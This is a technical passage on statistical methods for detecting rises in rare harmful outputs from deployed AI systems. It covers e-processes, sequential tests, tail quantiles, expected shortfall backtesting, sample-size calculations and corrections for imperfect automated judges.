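The obvious fix is to divide the 5% among the days. The shares must add up to 5% over an unlimited number of days, so they have to shrink. If day i gets a share proportional to 1/i², the test on day 30 must reach a p-value of about 0.00003. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this correction gave wider error bounds than a method designed for continuous checking, at every sample size they tried. The correction doesn't account for the fact that the daily tests share most of their data.

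*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the same problem at Netflix. During software releases, developers there tried to catch faults early by rerunning tests designed to be run only once, a habit known as peeking.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an operator can check at any time. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each output that the system has changed. Large capital is evidence of a change because the odds are set so that, if nothing has changed (the null hypothesis), the expected capital is at most 1, whatever rule the operator uses to decide when to stop.

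Ville's inequality makes this exact. If M(t) is the capital after t outputs and nothing has changed, then

P(M(t) ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. The inequality holds because the definition limits the average capital at stopping to at most 1. If the operator stopped as soon as the capital reached 20, and more than one run in 20 got that far, the average would exceed 1. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) also show in *On E-Backtesting* that, conversely, any test with a lifetime limit on false alarms can be rewritten as an e-process.

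In the running example, disasters make up 1 in 10,000 outputs before the change and 5 in 10,000 after it. A suitable bet multiplies the capital by how much more likely each output is at the second rate than at the first:

- a disaster multiplies it by 0.0005/0.0001 = 5
- any other output multiplies it by 0.9995/0.9999, a loss of about 0.04%

At the baseline rate, the average multiplier is 0.0001 × 5 + 0.9999 × (0.9995/0.9999) = 1, so the bet is fair. At the higher rate, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.000405 per output on average. The logarithm of the alarm level is 3.0, so the capital reaches it after roughly 7,400 outputs.

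That figure ignores overshoot, which occurs because the capital can cross 20 only when a disaster occurs and usually lands well above 20. Allowing for this, the average wait is about 8,900 outputs. The alarm sounds if there are two disasters within the first 560 outputs, three within 4,600, four within 8,600 or five within 12,600. The fixed test in the previous section compared one disaster with five and gave a p-value of 0.11. The e-process does better mainly because it treats the baseline rate as known.

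The bet is also designed for a particular new rate. If disasters rise to 3 in 10,000 instead of 5, the same bet needs about 36,000 outputs, again ignoring overshoot. If they rise only to 2 in 10,000, the capital tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. One remedy is to split the starting capital among bets on several rates. The total is still an e-process, and the best bet eventually makes up most of it.

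### Late changes and the time between false alarms

An e-process loses capital while nothing is wrong. After 100,000 outputs at the baseline rate, with the expected 10 disasters, the capital is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If the disaster rate then rises fivefold, the capital takes about 66,000 more outputs to reach 20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard way around this. The operator starts a new test at every output and raises the alarm when any of the tests does. For the bet above, the operator can track all the tests with a single number by resetting the capital to 1 before the next output whenever it is below 1. The average detection delay is then at most about 8,900 outputs, however late the change comes.

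A monitor that keeps returning to 1 loses the lifetime guarantee, because it will eventually raise a false alarm. The usual measure of how often this happens is the average run length, the mean number of outputs before a false alarm. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that if each separate test has a lifetime false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. An alarm level of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 outputs before a false alarm, which is useless to an operator who handles thousands a day.

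The true average run length can be much longer than the guarantee, however. In the running example it is roughly 110,000 outputs at that level, because a false alarm requires several disasters close together. An operator with 10,000 outputs a day would get a false alarm about every 11 days. Raising the alarm level to 1,000,000 would guarantee an average of at least a million outputs between false alarms, but detection would take about 34,000 outputs. Where the baseline is well understood, simulating the monitor and choosing a level between these two makes more sense.

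Factory control charts offer a guarantee about the average run length. Holmes, Kojadinovic and Verhoijsen (2022) point out in *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations* that such a chart eventually declares a change with probability one even when none has happened, which is a major drawback if false alarms do serious harm. In 1996, Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a monitor that instead has only a small, chosen probability of ever raising a false alarm.

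A monitor with a lifetime guarantee suits the trial of a new model version, where any harm is likely to be present from the first output and a false alarm might cancel the release. A monitor that restarts is better for a system that runs unchanged for months while its users change. An operator could also use both, starting a new lifetime monitor for each release and keeping a restarting one in the background.

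### The cost of monitoring without an end date

Some monitors stop after a preset number of outputs, and others can run forever. With the first kind, the operator must choose the end before monitoring starts, which *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (Gösmann, Kley and Dette, 2020) describes as an essential disadvantage. The second kind has to spread its allowance for false alarms over an unlimited future, which reduces its power to detect a change.

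*Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) describes how the length of monitoring affects the alarm level for a monitor that compares a baseline sample with later data and detects changes anywhere in the distribution. In large samples, the alarm level comes from the maximum of a particular random curve between 0 and u. For endless monitoring, u is 1. For monitoring with a planned end, u is a/(1 + a), where a is the length of the monitoring period divided by the length of the baseline. A monitoring period as long as the baseline gives u = 0.5, so the operator can set a lower alarm level than for endless monitoring and detect smaller changes. A period ten times as long as the baseline gives u ≈ 0.91, and little of this advantage may be left.

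A monitor that compares the baseline with all later outputs also loses power when a change comes late, because it mixes a few bad outputs with many ordinary ones. Boniece and colleagues address this by also comparing the baseline with only the most recent outputs, trying every possible starting point for the recent stretch. In one version, they also add sufficiently old monitoring data to the baseline. Gösmann and colleagues compare all the data before each possible change point with all the data after it, and in their simulations this detected more changes than two established schemes. However, they work out the method for means and linear models, not for tails.

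An endless test also has no natural point at which the developer can conclude that nothing is wrong. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once its error bounds are narrow enough to exclude any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has set. This lets the developer calculate the maximum sample size beforehand.

### From average risk to tail risk

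Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor for average loss, which they call risk. They assume only that the loss has known upper and lower limits. The monitor works in three steps:

1. From a labelled baseline sample, compute an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk.
2. After each new output, compute a lower confidence bound on the current risk, using a method that stays valid at all times together.
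3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave an image classifier several kinds of distorted handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points of error. Only shifted digits consistently raised the alarm, although they looked the least damaged to a human eye.

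If the loss is severity, this monitor would miss the change in the running example, because mean severity stays at 0.199. But the loss can be any bounded quantity, so the operator can set it to 1 for an output at or above a severity threshold and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the exceedance rate, and the monitor tracks the tail with the same guarantee. The tolerance should be relative, an option Podkopaev and Ramdas also provide, because an absolute tolerance of 5 percentage points would be far too large for an event that happens once in 10,000 outputs.

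The main difficulty is that the baseline rate is uncertain. If one output in 10,000 was a disaster, the true rate could be as high as 5.6 in 10,000 at the 97.5% confidence level. This upper limit is above the rate the operator wants to detect, and more data after the change will not lower it. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that ignores how rarely the loss differs from 0, would put the upper limit at about 137 in 10,000.

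If the baseline instead contained 100,000 outputs and 10 disasters, the exact upper bound would be 1.8 in 10,000. A well-chosen bet against that rate would detect the fivefold rise after about 20,000 outputs, ignoring overshoot. The operator can also avoid the problem by fixing an absolute limit, such as 2 disasters in 10,000, and testing whether the system exceeds it. This test needs no baseline sample, but it can show only that the rate is unacceptable, not that it has changed.

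Podkopaev and Ramdas offer one lower bound for data with a constant mean and another for a risk that drifts. The second tracks the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began, so earlier outputs can again dilute a recent increase. After 100,000 outputs at the baseline rate, the disaster rate would have to stay at 5 in 10,000 for another 27,000 outputs before even the true running rate passed 1.8 in 10,000.

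*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the same problem as change detection, where the date of the rise in risk is unknown. The expected detection delay depends inversely on the size of the rise. Rare failures are therefore slow to detect when the loss is an exceedance indicator, because a fivefold increase in disasters raises the average loss by only 0.0004.

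### Quantile bounds that hold at all times

An operator who would rather track a quantile can use Howard and Ramdas's bounds. If scores vary continuously and the 99% quantile is 40, each output has a 99% chance of scoring 40 or less, like a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. An e-process can therefore test whether the quantile is 40 by tracking which outputs score 40 or less. Running such a test for every candidate value and keeping the values not yet rejected produces a range that contains the true quantile at all times with a chosen probability. Howard and Ramdas extend the method to scores with ties. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the outputs to be independent and the distribution to stay the same while the range is being computed.

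For the quantile at level p, one of their ranges runs from the sample quantile at p − f to the one at p + f, where

f = 1.5 × √(p(1 − p) × ℓ) + 0.8 × ℓ

ℓ = (1.4 × log log(2.1t) + log(10/α)) / t

With 10,000 outputs and α = 5%, f is 0.005 at the 99% level, so the true 99% quantile lies between the sample's 98.5% and 99.5% quantiles. At the 99.9% level, f is 0.0021 and p + f exceeds 1, so the only upper limit is the top of the scale. A usable upper limit at that level requires about 32,000 outputs. To show that a quantile has risen, the operator needs a lower limit for the current outputs and an upper limit for the baseline, so the baseline must be the larger sample here too.

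Howard and Ramdas also give a range that covers all quantiles together, for operators who do not want to choose one in advance. Its margin is the same at every quantile, about 2.7 percentage points on either side after 10,000 outputs. It provides no upper limit for the 99% quantile until about 77,000 outputs, or for the 99.9% quantile until about 7.9 million. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it uses one margin for the whole distribution, which is much too wide for the tail. Allowing checks at any time makes the margin roughly twice that of a one-time bound, so matching the one-time bound takes about four times as much data.

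#### Software releases at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues applied these bounds to canary tests, in which a company gives a new software version to a small, random group of users and compares them with a group on the old version. One of their measures is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. They do not rely on the mean delay because it can stay the same while the tail gets heavier, and Netflix's engineers consider even rare long delays a severe fault. An extra second also matters more to a user with a slow connection, who is already waiting, than to one with a fast connection.

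Lindon and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the new version is at least as good at every threshold, meaning that for every possible delay, the share of users who wait longer is no larger than under the old version. The hypothesis is false if the share above even one threshold rises. In the running example, the share of outputs scoring above 10 rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, so the null hypothesis is false even though serious errors became rarer. Rejecting it does not establish that the new version is worse overall, and Lindon and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer.

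The test needs many outputs to detect a small difference. With Howard and Ramdas's simple formula for the bounds, two versions that differ by 0.04 percentage points would need about 210 million outputs each before their bounds separated. The method is better suited to delays that affect a few percent of users than to very rare disasters. For those, an operator should choose one threshold in advance and monitor only that threshold.

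### Betting on expected shortfall

Banks have to check whether their forecasts of expected shortfall are too low, a procedure called backtesting. Wang, Wang and Ziegel devised a statistic that lets a regulator do this continuously. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, restate it. For a loss L, a tail fraction τ, a stated quantile q and a stated expected shortfall r, it is

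e = max(L − q, 0) / (τ × (r − q))

The numerator is the amount by which the loss exceeds q, and the denominator is the average excess that the two stated figures imply. If q is correct and the true expected shortfall is no higher than r, the mean of e is at most 1. The operator turns e into an e-process by staking a fraction λ of the capital on each output, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λe. The operator can change λ between outputs but has to set it before seeing each one.

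For the worst 0.1% of outputs in the running example, q is 10 and r is 19. A disaster then gives e = 90/(0.001 × 9) = 10,000, and every other output gives 0. The mean of e is 1 at the baseline disaster rate and 5 at the current one. With a stake of 0.04%, a disaster multiplies the capital by 5 and any other output shrinks it by 0.04%. This is the same as the bet on disaster counts described earlier, but only because no loss on this scale lies between 10 and 100. With losses in dollars, e would grow with the size of each loss, so it could detect extreme losses that became larger without becoming more frequent.

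Expected shortfall does not change for the worst 1%, so the mean of e stays at 1 and the capital does not tend to grow.

#### When the quantile is unknown

The guarantee depends on a correct q. Wang and Yu show that replacing q with an estimate can only raise the mean of e, because expected shortfall is the minimum value of a formula, which reaches that minimum at the true quantile. If the operator in the running example used a quantile of 1 instead of 10 for the worst 0.1%, the mean of e would be 5.5 even with no change in the system, and false alarms would soon follow. An estimate that far off is unlikely with 10,000 baseline outputs, but smaller errors also bias e upward.

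One alternative drops the quantile and counts losses above the stated expected shortfall. These should make up no more than a fraction τ of all losses, since expected shortfall is at least as high as the quantile. Wang and Yu warn that this count misses cases where tail losses grow but do not become more frequent. It would also miss the change in the running example, where only disasters score above 19 and their share rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, still below the permitted 0.1%.

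Wang and Yu instead compute the capital for every plausible quantile and use the lowest figure. For independent losses, the procedure is:

1. From a calibration sample, find a lower bound that exceeds the true quantile with a probability of at most 0.1%.
2. During monitoring, track the capital for every possible quantile from that bound up to r.
3. Take the smallest capital, cap it at 40 and divide by 1.04. The cap and the division allow for the small chance that the bound was wrong.

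If even the lowest capital across the possible quantiles is large, the forecast of expected shortfall is too low. On a coarse rubric, the operator can lose very little by using the lowest capital. If the calibration sample is the baseline window of the running example, the bound is the severity of the 22nd worst output, which is 10. The lowest capital is always the one for a quantile of 10, the correct value, so the operator loses only the factor of 1.04.

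Financial losses are rarely independent, because volatile days come in clusters. Wang and Yu therefore assume a standard model in which the size of typical losses depends on recent ones, and take the minimum over the model's parameters too. The guarantee then depends on the model describing the true quantile throughout monitoring, and on a small safety margin added to the forecast. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Wang and Yu cite a proof that no statistic based only on one loss and its expected-shortfall forecast can, for every distribution with a finite mean, have a mean of at most 1 when the forecast is adequate and above 1 when it is too low.

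Oestmann and Dickhaus work out how many observations the original version needs for a given power, which belongs with the simulation results below.

For an AI system, r would normally be a limit the operator sets rather than a daily forecast. If the operator estimates it from a baseline window that contains a single disaster, the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Monitoring the tail index

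The same betting method can track the tail index ξ when severity has no upper limit. If the tail is an exact power law above a threshold u, the logarithm of L/u follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. To bet that the index has risen from ξ₀ to ξ₁, the operator multiplies the capital, at each loss above the threshold, by

(ξ₀/ξ₁) × (L/u)^(1/ξ₀ − 1/ξ₁)

For a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, each loss L above the threshold u multiplies the capital by half the square of L/u. A loss barely above the threshold halves the capital, one at twice the threshold doubles it, and one at ten times the threshold multiplies it by 50, which is enough to raise the alarm from a starting capital of 1. After the change, the alarm takes an average of 13 losses above the threshold, or about 1,300 outputs if 1% of outputs have losses that large.

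This speed depends on strong assumptions. If the baseline index were 0.3 instead of 0.25, the average multiplier would be 1.25 even with no change in the system, and Ville's inequality would no longer limit false alarms. The power law is only approximate and the baseline index is an estimate, so the operator needs a margin for both. The monitor also doesn't measure how often losses pass the threshold, so it should run alongside an exceedance monitor.

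### Monitoring with few or no labels

All these monitors need a trustworthy severity score for each output they use. Having people carefully review every output of a busy system is too expensive, so the operator may have reliable scores for a small sample and scores from a cheap automatic judge for the rest.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of score. In each period, they estimate the average loss as

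η × (mean cheap score on unreviewed outputs) + mean of (true score − η × cheap score) on reviewed outputs

The second term corrects for the cheap judge's errors, so the estimate is right on average however poor that judge is. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the cheap scores. If those scores are accurate, the estimate varies less than one based on the reviewed outputs alone, and the alarm can come sooner. Zhang and colleagues then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and obtain the same kind of lifetime guarantee, without assuming anything about the quality of the cheap judge.

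Their monitor tracks the mean. The formula would also work for an exceedance indicator, since it is a loss between 0 and 1, but the correction would then depend on reviewers finding disasters. At 100 reviewed outputs a day and a rate of 5 in 10,000, they would find one about every 20 days. If the cheap judge missed a new type of disaster, the reviewers' findings would be the operator's only evidence of it.

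Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), track large errors instead of the mean and use no labels after deployment. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Using labelled baseline data, they choose one threshold for true errors and another for predicted errors, so that inputs with predicted errors above the second threshold match those with true errors above the first as reliably as possible. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the threshold.

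The second model only has to rank errors roughly. In experiments on four tabular datasets, including ones on house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrong flags are no more common after deployment than in the baseline data, which cannot be checked without labels. Amoukou and colleagues report that realistic changes violated this assumption only slightly. The method also counts every large error that the second model fails to flag as if it had not occurred. Suppose 10% of baseline errors are large and the model flags 72% of them. If it still flags 72% of large errors after deployment, their true share must rise to almost 14% before an alarm is possible, even with unlimited data and no tolerance.

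The "large" errors here are also much more common than disasters. Amoukou and colleagues search for error thresholds from the median upwards, and the highest threshold in their illustration is the 95% quantile. A model trained to predict errors that occur once in 10,000 outputs would have very few examples to learn from.

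## Statistical theory: what finite samples and imperfect scores allow

In the running example, disasters become five times as common, yet the exceedance test on two windows of 10,000 outputs gives a p-value of 0.11. An operator can calculate in advance how many outputs would be enough, given the size of the change, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the power, which is the probability that the test detects a change of that size. The figures below are for a rise in the disaster rate from 1 to 5 in 10,000, a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 80% power.

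### Sample sizes for a fivefold rise

Suppose first that the operator already knows the baseline rate. If disasters are independent, the number in n outputs roughly follows a Poisson distribution, with mean n/10,000 before the change and 5n/10,000 after it. With an alarm set at three disasters, 80% power requires about 8,600 outputs, but the false-alarm rate over that many outputs is 5.6%, which is slightly too high. Raising the threshold to four disasters lowers the false-alarm rate to an acceptable 2.6%, and 80% power then requires about 11,000 outputs after the change, enough to expect 5.5 disasters.

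If the operator has to estimate the baseline rate from a window of the same length, both counts are subject to chance. The usual approximation for the number of outputs per window is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates before and after the change, 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. The result is about 23,000 outputs per window, with an average of 2.3 disasters in the first and 11.5 in the second. This is slightly optimistic for such low counts. The exact exceedance test has about 76% power at that size and needs about 25,000 outputs per window to reach 80%. With 10,000 per window its power is only about 31%, so the p-value of 0.11 was an unsurprising result.

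A longer baseline reduces the number of outputs needed after the change. With 100,000 baseline outputs, the exceedance test needs only about 13,000, not many more than if the rate were known. Collecting the baseline does not delay the alarm, because those outputs accumulate while nothing is wrong.

For a given ratio between the two rates, detecting a rise requires the same number of disasters however rare they are. Detecting a fivefold rise takes about 14 disasters across the two windows, so a rise from 1 to 5 in a million would require about 2.3 million outputs per window. Smaller ratios are much harder to detect. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 185,000 outputs per window.

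Most benchmarks are far smaller than this. Even after the change, a run of a 1,000-item benchmark would produce no disasters 61% of the time (0.9995 to the power of 1,000). An operator who treated a single disaster as an alarm would therefore usually miss the change, and would also get a false alarm in about 10% of runs on the unchanged system. Importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common in testing and then corrects for this, can reduce the number of test items needed before release.

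An operator with a fixed daily budget can instead calculate the smallest change that a week of data would reveal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) does this for Pinterest, which estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. For a comparison of one week with another, the smallest change detectable with 80% power in a two-sided test is about 0.76 times the margin of error of a single day's estimate. With 10,000 scored outputs a day and a baseline of 1 disaster in 10,000, that margin is 1.96 in 10,000, so the smallest detectable rise is from 1 to about 2.5 in 10,000. However, the formula uses the baseline's noise for both weeks. A higher rate is also noisier, and allowing for this raises the smallest detectable rate to about 3.2 in 10,000.

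### When no disaster has occurred

A monitoring window with no disasters does not rule out a substantial disaster rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3.0. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Seeing no disasters in 1,000 outputs is thus compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the baseline rate in the running example. Ruling out a rate of 5 in 10,000 takes 6,000 outputs without a disaster, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A good system can easily fail such a trial, since one with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 55% chance of producing 6,000 outputs without a disaster. If one disaster occurs in n outputs, the upper limit on the rate is 4.7/n, and if two occur, it is 6.3/n.

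The rule of three can also limit estimates of how often an automated judge catches defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality gate for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of conversations, and the gate had flagged none of them. The rule therefore gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 13% (3/23) on the share of such defects the gate catches.

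The rule holds only if the operator chooses the window before looking at the outcomes, so it does not apply to a clean stretch picked afterwards, such as the longest one in the past year.

### Sample sizes for the tail index

For losses with no upper limit, the operator may want to know whether the tail index ξ has risen. The standard error of the Hill estimator follows from the power law it assumes, under which log(L/u) above a threshold u has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so each log excess has a standard deviation of ξ. The Hill estimator averages k of them, and averaging divides the standard deviation by √k:

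SE(ξ̂) = ξ/√k

To tell an index of 0.25 from one of 0.35, the operator can use the earlier sample-size formula with ξ² in place of each rate in the numerator and the two indices in the denominator:

k = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.25² + 0.35²) / 0.10² ≈ 114

Each window therefore needs about 114 tail outputs, or 11,400 outputs if the tail is the top 1%. The change is large, raising the chance that a tail loss exceeds ten times the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 720. But hardly any of the 114 losses will be that large, so the frequency of extreme losses has to be inferred from moderate ones.

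That inference assumes the power law is exact from the threshold upwards. The generalized Pareto fit assumes less but has a larger standard error, so the same comparison needs about 2,100 tail outputs per window, or 210,000 outputs in total.

#### Choosing the threshold

Real severities usually follow a power law only approximately, and the approximation improves further out in the tail. A lower threshold therefore makes the Hill estimate less noisy but more biased.

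Suppose the losses of all outputs follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.25, so that the tail approaches a power law but never quite reaches it. For a window of 10,000 outputs, the Hill estimator behaves as follows:

| Share of outputs used | k | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
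| Top 0.3% | 30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. Using the top 10% gives the smallest standard error but by far the largest total error, so an operator who looked only at the standard error would choose it. The total error is smallest near the top 0.3%, but the operator cannot calculate it without knowing the true ξ.

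Collecting more data at the same share reduces the standard error but not the bias, so the operator should use a smaller share for a larger window. When comparing windows, however, the operator should use the same share in both, because much of the bias then cancels. A fixed threshold can mislead because the estimate can change when only the scale of the losses has changed. If every loss in this example doubled, the average estimate at the old 1% threshold would rise from 0.34 to 0.41, although ξ had not changed.

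### Clustered failures

All these figures assume independent outputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven two-sample tests for monitoring clinical models, and they make the same assumption. In practice, failures often cluster, as when an agent repeats the same mistake throughout a long session.

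Suppose disasters occur in independent incidents, each of which produces one or more of them. The variance of the disaster count is then larger than under independence by a factor of

(mean of the squared incident size) / (mean incident size)

If every incident produces 5 disasters, the factor is 5, and each window needs about 116,000 outputs instead of 23,000. For the same mean, the factor is larger when incidents vary in size. If half of them produce 1 disaster and half produce 9, the factor is 41/5 = 8.2, and each window needs about 190,000 outputs. The operator can remove this inflation by counting incidents instead of disasters, but that count would not rise if incidents became larger without becoming more frequent.

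Repeated runs of a benchmark raise the same problem. Twenty runs of 1,000 prompts produce 20,000 outputs. If disasters occur at random across prompts and runs, these outputs are nearly as informative as 20,000 separate prompts. If the system fails every time on a few particular prompts, the operator still has a sample of only 1,000. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, therefore does not count repeated runs of a task as new cases. When it resamples the data to calculate uncertainty, it keeps all runs of a task together, and does the same for all cases from one patient or customer.

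Correlation over time also reduces the effective sample. Dobi and colleagues give the factor by which it inflates the variance of a seven-day average:

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − ℓ/7) × ρ(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1 to 6

where ρ(ℓ) is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart. If that correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the factor is 2.4, so a week of data is worth about three independent days. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for detectable changes as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

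### Claims that need a limit on severity

Some claims cannot be tested reliably however large the sample is. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) studied tests of whether a mean equals a given value. They proved that if such a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most 5% against every alternative. The test therefore detects a different mean no more often than an alarm that ignores the data and sounds at random 5% of the time.

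The proof relies on rare, enormous values. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss to each of a system's outputs raises the mean loss by $1,000 per output. But 99% of windows of 10,000 outputs contain no such loss, so any test gives almost the same results as before. Making the loss both rarer and larger can raise the mean to any level while keeping the data as close as one likes to the original.

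*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that no method can give finite confidence intervals for the mean of an unbounded outcome that are valid for every distribution. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) explains that if a procedure always returns a finite interval, that interval is almost certain to miss the true mean for some distributions.

The t-test, which divides the sample mean's distance from a target by its estimated standard error, can fail when large losses are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose nearly every output costs $0.90, but one in 100,000 costs about $10,000, so the mean is exactly $1. In about 90% of windows of 10,000 outputs, every output costs $0.90. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the test wrongly indicates with complete confidence that the mean is below $1.

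Because severity scores cannot be negative, an operator can use a sample to show that mean severity is above a set level. The operator cannot show that it is below one, because even non-negative data allow no useful upper limit on the mean, as Chen (2023) sets out to show in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) studies tests of whether the mean of non-negative data exceeds a set level. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) does too, and allows data with no upper limit and even infinite variance.

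The operator therefore cannot prove that the average stayed the same, because that requires an upper bound on the current mean. The operator also cannot prove that expected shortfall rose from one window to the next, because expected shortfall is a mean over the tail and proving a rise requires an upper bound on its baseline value. The operator can still show that expected shortfall exceeds a fixed threshold.

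Exceedance rates avoid the problem because each output counts as either 0 or 1. Quantiles also avoid it because they depend on how many outputs exceed a given severity, not on how far they exceed it. The tail index ξ is still affected because it describes what happens in the limit of ever larger losses, so a change confined to losses far beyond any in the sample can alter it.

#### What a limit allows

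*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids the impossibility result by requiring a known finite range, which a severity rubric with a top score provides. The rule of three shows how much the size of the range matters. If the worst possible severity is M, then n harmless outputs cannot rule out a mean severity of about 3M/n. For 10,000 harmless outputs, that is 0.03 if M is 100, and $300 per output if the worst case is a loss of $1 million.

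The upper limit on mean severity also depends on the method used to compute it. In the baseline window of the running example, mean severity is 0.199. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of 0 to 100, adds 1.22 to this for a 95% upper limit, which is valid but too wide to be useful. The usual normal approximation adds 0.023, but the resulting limit is not guaranteed to be valid at this sample size. The Gaffke interval is valid for bounded data at any sample size, and its width approaches that of the normal interval in large samples. It was shorter than the alternatives in the numerical experiments of *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, often by a wide margin when the variance was small.

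*Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the moments of the distribution instead of its range, which allows losses with no upper limit. But the data alone cannot confirm such a restriction, so the operator has to justify it from outside knowledge, such as an insurance cap or a limit on what an agent can spend.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The sample sizes above also assume a judge that never errs. Two numbers describe the errors of a real one. Sensitivity is the share of true disasters that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the resulting rate of flags:

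flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true disaster rate. When disasters are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. With perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, true rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000 become flag rates of about 11 and 15. The difference is still 4 in 10,000, but the false alarms add noise to both windows, and detecting the rise takes about 100,000 outputs per window.

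| Specificity | Flags per 10,000, before | Flags per 10,000, after | Outputs per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 23,000 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 6 | 31,000 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 15 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 101 | 105 | 810,000 |

Imperfect sensitivity costs less. If the judge with 99.9% specificity caught only 80% of disasters, the requirement would rise from 100,000 to about 150,000. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where they write their labelling prompts to minimize false positives as long as sensitivity stays acceptable. (How often judges detect real errors is a matter for the experiments on language models.)

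A change in the judge can also look like a change in the system. If the judge's specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.86%, perhaps after a model update, the flag rate rises by 4 in 10,000 with no new disasters. More data would make this false result more statistically significant. When an alert fires at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues therefore relabel the same items and send the positives that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

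#### Correcting the rate

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In practice, the error rates are estimates from a calibration set of human-labelled outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates, and a way to divide the labels that shortens the interval. For rare disasters, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity. At a disaster rate of 5 in 10,000, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected rate by about one point, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.0005 points.

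Suppose people check 5,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge flagged 5 of them. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 3 to 23 in 10,000. If the flag rate is 15 in 10,000, the true disaster rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12 in 10,000. Reducing the standard error of the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 human labels, far more than the operator would need to compare the two windows by hand.

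Published corrections have failed in this way at much higher rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to find recommended items that do not exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 91/94 for its classifier, so the correction is valid only for flag rates of at least 3.2%, and lower rates become zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is barely above 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

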